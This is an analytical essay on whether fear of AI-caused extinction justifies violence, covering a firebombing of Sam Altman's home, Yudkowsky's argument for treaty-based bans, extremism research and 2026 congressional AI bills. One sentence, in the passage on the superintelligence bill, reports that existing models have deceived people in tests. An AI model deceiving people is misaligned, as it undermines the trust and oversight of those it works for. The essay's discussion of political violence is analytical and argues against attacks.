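Some people conclude from this argument that the forecast is too dangerous to spread. Others conclude that its advocates do not believe it, as Solana did in 2023 when he compared them to people who call abortion murder. A short LessWrong post, *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, describes how frustrating this accusation is. The writer believes in the danger and is not violent, so the conversation turns to whether the writer is honest. The writer still sees some sense in the reaction, because ideas that push people toward drastic acts are dangerous and others are right to be wary of them.

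Kirchner is the critics' best evidence. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he had said that almost anything he did would be justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill "everyone and every living thing on earth". He had apparently followed nearly all of the steps above. But hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement that extinction was a serious risk, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Part of the reason is that most of them put the risk far lower than Yudkowsky does, but the people at MIRI who share his estimate have not attacked anyone either.

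The second step is flawed because the right to defend others normally covers only force that has a reasonable chance of stopping the threat. Killing a bystander is not self-defense, however great the danger, and neither is killing someone whose death would not reduce that danger.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky disputed this step of the argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published after the attack. He argued that violence by individuals cannot prevent the disaster, however certain someone is that it is coming. He compared this to a parent whose child has terminal cancer, who could not cure the child by killing puppies no matter how certain the diagnosis was.

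His reasons are about how the industry works. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one company at random, the others would buy the chips that company would have bought from Nvidia, which sells everything it can make. No single researcher is essential either, since somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later.

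He then argued that partial success does not help. Stopping one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, so even a small effort does some good. But shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. A ban therefore has to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence in Iceland could kill people in a city that had banned data centers. Only states acting together can impose such a ban.

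Yudkowsky also expanded the distinction between lawful and unlawful force that he had drawn in his first addendum to the TIME article. In a well-run state, he wrote, force comes from a short list of known sources with rules anyone can learn, so people who pay their taxes know nobody will shoot them. He wanted the force behind an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He argued that Altman, like everyone else, should have to fear only the law, and that the law should forbid him to build a superintelligence.

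He drew a parallel with the early nuclear age. In 1945, many people expected that nuclear weapons would spread to every country and that a war would then kill their families. They responded by building an international system against proliferation, not by attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their fear was sincere. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of that system despite hating each other.

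### How well the answer holds up

Someone can be fully convinced of the forecast and still reject violence because it would fail, so believing the forecast does not require favoring violence. Rejecting violence is not a sign of insincerity either, since a person who thinks an attack would be useless has no reason to carry one out to prove their belief.

Yudkowsky's argument against violence is less complete as advice to someone already tempted by it. Under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a commenter objected to his analogy about puppies and cancer because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on the race to build AI. The commenter thought a better comparison was a crusader against cancer who decides to bomb nuclear power plants. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might be trying to frighten the whole industry instead of removing one man. The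 suspect's alleged wish to "lead by example" is consistent with that motive, and Yudkowsky's point that executives are replaceable does not fully answer it. His point about universality does, because intimidation in San Francisco would not stop laboratories in other countries.

It is also hasty to call a short delay worthless. One more day of life for everyone on Earth would add up to about 22 million years, so a crude tally might seem to favor almost any act that gained a day. The firebombing caused no delay, but the case against such attacks should rest instead on Yudkowsky's other claim, that violence harms the cause. Suppose a treaty would save eight billion people with an average of forty years left to live, or 320 billion years in total. An attack that lowered the chance of a treaty by one in ten thousand would lose an expected 32 million years, more than a day's delay would gain.

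The commenters argued at length over the evidence on how much violence harms a cause. One had reviewed the research a few months earlier and was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, 90% confident that peaceful ones do, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Others distrusted the studies, arguing that few scholars would want to publish a paper showing that violence works and that successful violent movements tend to rewrite their own history. Someone pointed to members of the Weather Underground, the American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, who later got comfortable university posts. Someone replied that the members' careers don't show whether the group achieved its aims.

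In a more troubling comment, one reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can supply it, citing the English Parliament, which fought Charles I in the name of laws he was breaking. The reader also wrote that "we should neither expect nor hope" that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that almost everyone who takes the danger seriously understands why violence would not help, but this reader, who was on his side of the argument, did not accept that conclusion.

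He wrote that he argued from results instead of morality because some good people would accept a moral argument and others would find it unconvincing, while an argument from results should work on both. This explains his answer at TED in 2023, but such an argument won't restrain someone who expects violence to work. A flat rule against killing people is more reliable, because desperate people are the most likely to miscalculate.

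Yudkowsky also accused some accelerationists of goading his side into violence, before and after the attack, because they expected to gain from it. He reproduced social media posts as evidence and called the people responsible "bad apples and not a bad barrel". The posts may have been taunts, but he was guessing at the motive, and some of those people may simply have believed the four-step argument.

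### The quotations and the wording of 2023

The attack revived the dispute over what Yudkowsky had written in TIME. He complained that opponents attributed the quotation "bombing datacenters" to him, when he had written that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said the difference was important because his phrase could only mean states defending a ban, whereas the invented one could describe a man with a truck bomb. He also objected to a made-up quotation about "nuking" data centers. He wrote that a conventional missile would do, and that he considered the taboo on using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the postwar era.

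He is right about the quotation marks, and the version about nuclear weapons is false even as a paraphrase. It had been circulating since 2023, when Andreessen and Thierer repeated it. "Bombing data centers" is a fair summary of an airstrike if the writer also mentions the ban and the states enforcing it. Omitting them is misleading, and more seriously so after a man had thrown a firebomb.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for having mentioned airstrikes. He said that critics would otherwise have claimed he did not realize somebody would have to enforce the treaty. He also repeated his 2023 point that wars start when governments misjudge one another, now citing the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as weakness. His new example was North Korea, which he imagined stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. In 2023 he had used Russia,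 a much harder case. The argument for plain warnings is a good one between governments, but it is weaker as a defense of a magazine article, since the readers were ordinary people and no coalition existed that could have given the warning. Yudkowsky added that TIME had given him one day to write the article.

In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), Liron Shapira debated Yudkowsky's wording with John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google. Shapira hosts a podcast about AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%. The two agreed that Yudkowsky was not to blame for someone else's crime. Shapira argued that calling the whole policy a call for violence is misleading, because airstrikes lie at the end of only one of its many branches. If it were a call for violence, every law enforced with prison would be one too.

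Alioto replied that Shapira was describing a milder proposal than the one in TIME. Shapira spoke of punishing countries that violated a treaty, but the article called for striking a country outside the agreement, with no exception for allies and no mention of the people who work in data centers. Alioto's reading of the article was more accurate than Shapira's on this point. Alioto also asked whether the coalition would strike a data center under the Kremlin.

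Alioto also argued that violent language silences the person who uses it. He advised people who fear AI to imitate the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons by persuasion, rather than the Weather Underground. But Yudkowsky's proposal was also an attempt to persuade governments, and arms control has relied on threats as well as persuasion. Shapira asked Alioto whether he would support the treaty if he came to believe the forecast. Alioto declined to say, saying he was no expert in politics or military matters. His answer leaves open whether he objected to the wording or only to the forecast behind it.

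### What researchers of extremism concluded

The researchers who wrote about the attack argued from comparison and theory, and none had measured whether warnings of extinction make people violent. They mostly declined to blame the campaign groups.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, placed the firebombing in a longer series of attacks. His *War Against Technology* (2026) lists arson at the site of an AI data center in France, sabotage of power cables that blacked out 45,000 homes in Berlin, and the arrest in Rome of a man allegedly inspired by the Unabomber. Anarchists carried out the French and German attacks and cited surveillance, war and damage to nature as their reasons. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Fear of superintelligence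 does not appear as a motive in any of these cases, so the trend is weak evidence for blaming people who warn about it.

In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano regarded the suspect in the Altman case as having no ties to a particular ideology or network. The influence that stands out in his account is unrelated to AI. The suspect was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and had talked in a podcast interview about "Luigi'ing" tech executives. Lubrano feared copycats, especially since some people online had cheered the attack. But he warned that treating peaceful critics as a security threat would confirm what the most radical critics already say.

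*Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, gives the closest analysis of extinction fears and sets out a framework by the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage. Most grievances about AI concern harm that has already happened, such as a lost job. Fear of extinction concerns harm still to come, so in this framework it can lead to violence only when the threat seems credible and lawful ways of stopping it seem closed. Attackers may then choose people and equipment whose loss would delay the technology, rather than symbolic targets. If the most prominent targets get better protection, violence may move to easier ones, such as researchers on open campuses.

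The article is theoretical, and its author did not test the argument against data or predict a rate of attacks. Still, its two conditions help clarify the dispute of April 2026. Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt wanted to weaken the first condition by having people talk less about doom, while PauseAI wanted to weaken the second by giving frightened people something lawful to do. On this account, the riskiest message is both that AI will kill everyone and that nothing can be done about it. Yudkowsky came close to saying this in 2022, when he called survival unattainable. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is more hopeful because it presents a treaty as difficult but possible.

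Jordyn Abrams, of George Washington University's Program on Extremism, put more weight on language. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), she argued that expecting the end of the world makes people more willing to take risks and support extreme acts. Her examples include the Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came from the rationalist community and embraced violence as a way to stop AI. Abrams added that the leader does not represent that community. She directed most of her criticism at industry leaders, including Altman and Musk. She also cited a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Very few of those people have become violent, which counts against a strong version of her argument.

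An earlier article, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), stressed that people may act on their own if they think neither companies nor the government will respond to them. Democratic procedures are also slow compared with the danger these people perceive. Abrams wanted the authorities to look for signs of violent intent instead of monitoring opposition to data centers in general. Fourteen states were then considering moratoriums on new data centers, and she thought such measures might relieve some of the pressure.

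## Lawmakers and critics in 2026

Extremism researchers hoped that lawful measures would relieve some of the pressure that can lead to violence. By the time of the April attack on Altman's home, a few members of Congress had begun to meet people who fear extinction, and to write bills. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which calls for a ban by treaty, in the chambers of Congress. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post marking the book's first anniversary, and list Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon among the people who had praised the book.

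On March 4, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, posted a video on X about a trip to Silicon Valley, where he had asked "some of the leading AI experts" whether AI would become smarter than humans and whether that would put humanity in danger. Yudkowsky was one of the people he filmed. In 2023, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question based on Yudkowsky's forecast, but Sanders asked him about it seriously.

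### The data center bill

On March 25, three weeks after the video, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The Senate version is S. 4214. An identical House bill, H.R. 9442, went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Fortune called the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber.

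The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The government would have to review AI products before release to make sure they did not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The gains from AI would have to reach workers. New data centers could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would need local approval and union jobs.

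The bill would let existing data centers keep running and training models at their current size, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted to shut the large ones down. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold future permits, but the bill does not involve military force.

The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones Congress would have to pass. Yudkowsky reportedly thinks this clause came from a conversation with the people who wrote the bill. He may be right, since Sanders had met him by early March and the clause serves a purpose he had set out in TIME, keeping banned work from moving abroad. MIRI's draft treaty would also cut off chips to countries that stayed outside it. But the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China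 since 2022, so a Senate office could easily have come up with the clause without him.

The sponsors said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, that they wanted to keep countries from racing to automate jobs away on a vast scale or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Ocasio-Cortez's statement was mostly about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills, though she also mentioned "existential harm".

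Taken literally, the export clause would require a country to have laws comparable to everything on the list, including sharing AI's profits with the public and protecting union jobs at data centers. Hardly any U.S. ally would qualify on the day the bill became law, and the United States itself would not qualify either. The ban also would not affect chips that China designs and makes at home.

The findings in Sanders's bill, which set out why Congress should act, do not mention Yudkowsky or MIRI. They quote ten warnings, mostly from the heads of technology companies, and six of the ten are about jobs. Only Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gives a probability of extinction, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would "wipe us out". The findings also quote the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought its proposal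 did not go far enough.

People who worry about AI risk disagreed over whether the bill amounted to a pause. In a discussion on Asterisk's newsletter, one commenter argued that it did, because its sponsors now introduced it as a pause for the safety of humanity and its export ban put existential risk first. The commenter was quoting a description of the ban, and the phrase "existential risk" does not appear in the bill. The commenter also wrote of Sanders's "reorientation" on the subject and thought the bill might be useful mainly for building a coalition. That is probably its best use, since it had little chance of becoming law.

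### After Coxon's resignation

Congress paid much more attention in September, though not because of Yudkowsky. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research.

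Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported in Axios that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was pushing a bill he had written with a Republican to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill.

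House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and only four days of session remained before the election. President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. MIRI had gambled in 2024 that candor about extinction would work better than tact, and this lawmaker's reaction shows the risk. The dozens of members who responded the other way suggest that candor can also work, although they were responding to a company insider who had given up his equity rather than a campaigner.

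On September 23 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, and work on the most advanced AI would stop until it had written them.

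| | The TIME article, 2023 | Data center bill, March 2026 | Superintelligence bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and existing large clusters | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence, and for a time the most advanced AI |
| Until when | Indefinitely | Until Congress passes the required laws | Permanently for superintelligence, and until new rules exist for the rest |
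| Other countries | Agreements on enforcement and on keeping banned work from moving | No AI hardware unless they have comparable laws | Agreements to ban superintelligence, which American officials must seek |
| Last resort | Airstrikes, at some risk of nuclear war | Inspections and refusal of permits | Up to 20 years in prison |

The September bill is closer to Yudkowsky's goal than anything lawmakers proposed in 2023, when even the most worried senators wanted licenses. Its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, however, and in that respect the bill is closer to Torres's position.

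Read strictly, the bill could also forbid systems that are far from superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the "precursor characteristics" that would bring a system under the ban, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Researchers have already seen existing models deceive people in tests. Casar denied that the bill would pause all AI and said he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

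Some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Yudkowsky had made the same forecast in TIME in 2023, when it seemed eccentric to most reporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted something "more measured".

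A week later a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing in 2023, heard from Daniel Kokotajlo. He had forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned partly because he lost confidence in the company, and now runs a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told senators that AI companies had about a 50% chance of fully automating their own research by the end of 2028. He warned that people would then depend on explanations written by AI to understand what was happening.

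### Silence about the strikes

None of the lawmakers quoted in these reports mentioned airstrikes or pivotal acts, whether to support them or to discredit the people giving the warnings. No serving official seems to have mentioned them elsewhere in 2026, though an aside in a hearing could have gone unreported. Jacob Stokes had already left government when he suggested planning for strikes on China that August.

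In his September speech to the United Nations, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, the closest thing to an official attack on an international halt. He was objecting to world control, as Andreessen had in 2023, and did not mention bombs. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, by contrast called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

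The sponsors' silence is easy to understand. They were writing American law, which the police and courts would enforce against people who live under it, so their bills fit Yudkowsky's account of lawful force much better than a strike on a country outside a treaty does. It is harder to explain why opponents did not use the TIME article, which Andreessen's side had used freely in 2023. One likely reason is that the warnings Congress was reacting to in September came from current and former employees of the AI companies, who were not responsible for Yudkowsky's wording.

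Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The September bill would require the new department to work with the State Department toward such agreements. But his proposal left out force, and the reports describe no plan for the hardest problem, a country that refuses.

### The essays of autumn 2026

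Several critics thought the people warning Congress should not be advising it at all. Coxon's resignation prompted at least one of their essays, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), which began with the resignation letter and argued that readers could not judge the warning without understanding who was giving it. Duncan wrote that the loudest voices come from a 25-year-old internet subculture whose alumni staff the laboratories, the safety institutes and the foundations "that decide what 'AI safety' means". Duncan objected that one community supplies the builders, the inspectors and the people who pay the inspectors, but said it was not a secret society.

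Greenwood (2026), who writes a newsletter on drones, made a similar point with a comic analogy in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood imagined a government that left drones unregulated, sidelined its aviation safety experts, and let well-paid enthusiasts spend their time on the danger of superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while real drones kept hitting airliners. Greenwood linked the TIME article as an example of a "very weird thing to say", and favored the slow, dull process that had produced the actual drone rules, run by people with long experience of safety.

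Greenwood was right that the public has other worries, such as jobs, scams and data centers, and that companies could use talk of extinction to get themselves a regulatory cartel. Andreessen, from the opposite side of politics, had said much the same about bootleggers. But the analogy assumes that the feared event is as absurd as dogs growing thumbs. AI systems do become more capable every year, and the heads of the companies building them have signed a statement about extinction. Drone regulators can also learn from each crash, while Yudkowsky's central argument is that nobody would survive the first AI failure to learn from it.

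The harshest essay, Gyges's *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), came out in October and opened with "These people shouldn’t make policy." Much of it, like its title, concerns private lives, which have no bearing on whether a treaty is a good idea. On policy, Gyges argued that everyone else in AI safety serves as a "smokescreen" for Yudkowsky and a small group around him. Gyges reprinted the TIME passage about nuclear risk in full and described Yudkowsky as advocating "risking nuclear war to prevent AI research from happening anywhere on Earth".

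Gyges's version is fairer than Andreessen's or Thierer's, because Gyges did not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting nuclear strikes. It still leaves out the treaty and overstates the scope of the proposal, since the passage refers to large training runs and Yudkowsky had been willing to exempt some AI for biology. Gyges could fairly cite the article to argue that Yudkowsky should not make policy, because it was a policy proposal that he published under his own name. But neither bill in Congress contained the part Gyges objected to, which weakens the argument.

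Gyges also wrote that Yudkowsky "is advising" Sanders on AI policy. The essay's opening supports this with a still from the March 4 video, which shows that they met and that Sanders wanted the public to know it. The still doesn't prove a continuing advisory role, though the export clause may turn out to be evidence of one.

Established outlets made related arguments but said less about the subculture. The conservative site Townhall cast doubt on the account of Coxon's departure in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026). On the left, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works with Gebru at DAIR, had criticized Sanders himself in May on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Their episode covered an event on the existential threat of AI that he had hosted with Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute.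 Bender called the recording "really a horrifying artifact". Torres was meanwhile using their newsletter to press journalists to report the movement's goals. Bender, Hanna and Torres share a view that Politico had quoted in 2023, that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does.

In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Hauser (2026) asked why advocates who believed in the catastrophe were not willing to give up some of their other policy preferences to prevent it. This is a much better version of Solana's complaint that people who predicted extinction did not act as if they meant it, because they could meet Hauser's challenge with an ordinary political sacrifice and Solana's only with violence. Hauser's challenge also applies to progressives. Someone who wanted the export clause to slow a dangerous race would drop the requirement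 that other countries adopt comparable rules on union jobs, because that requirement makes it harder for any of them to cooperate.

### Judging a proposal apart from its authors

The usual reply to such essays is that a proposal should be judged on its merits, whoever thought of it. If a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, banning it is sensible even if the first people to say so were strange. Alexander (2026) argues on the merits in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it. Alexander answered that each generation of AI models had been better than the last at nearly everything, and that nobody had a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of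 human ability. He also cited Pinker's failed predictions since 2019. Facts about anyone's private life would not settle that dispute. Alexander did not keep entirely to his own standard, since he also called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonorable.

Sam Altman is the person most often quoted to prove that Yudkowsky is influential. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman went on to build the technology, while Yudkowsky wants to prohibit it. Yudkowsky's influence can lead to either conclusion, so it cannot show that either one is wrong.

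Members of Congress are in a harder position than Alexander or Pinker. Few of them can check a technical forecast, so they rely on whether the experts agree, and it matters where those experts got their views. Suppose a senator starts out undecided and consults five advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If all five have studied the question separately and agree, the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3. Real experts fall somewhere between these cases. Gyges and Duncan are therefore right that many similar warnings are weaker evidence when they come from a common source, though this does not make the warnings false.

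Gyges went too far in treating denials of Yudkowsky's influence as further evidence of it. If admissions are proof and denials are concealment, no answer could count against the claim. But the suspicion has some basis, since MIRI decided in 2024 to look for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. A reader who knew only the new spokesperson would not know how much of the message was Yudkowsky's.

The remedy for that is disclosure, which is fairer than exclusion. Sanders provided some by publishing his conversation with Yudkowsky, although the findings in his bill rely on statements by other people. Open Philanthropy's funding of congressional fellows in 2023 is a better example of what worried critics, because a fellow's salary can shape advice without appearing in any bill. The September bill would create a board to advise the AI department on science and technology, and the sponsors could require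 its members to declare their employers, funders and shares in AI companies. Congress could then hear from people who fear extinction, and from the aviation-style safety experts Greenwood prefers, and know who was paying each of them.
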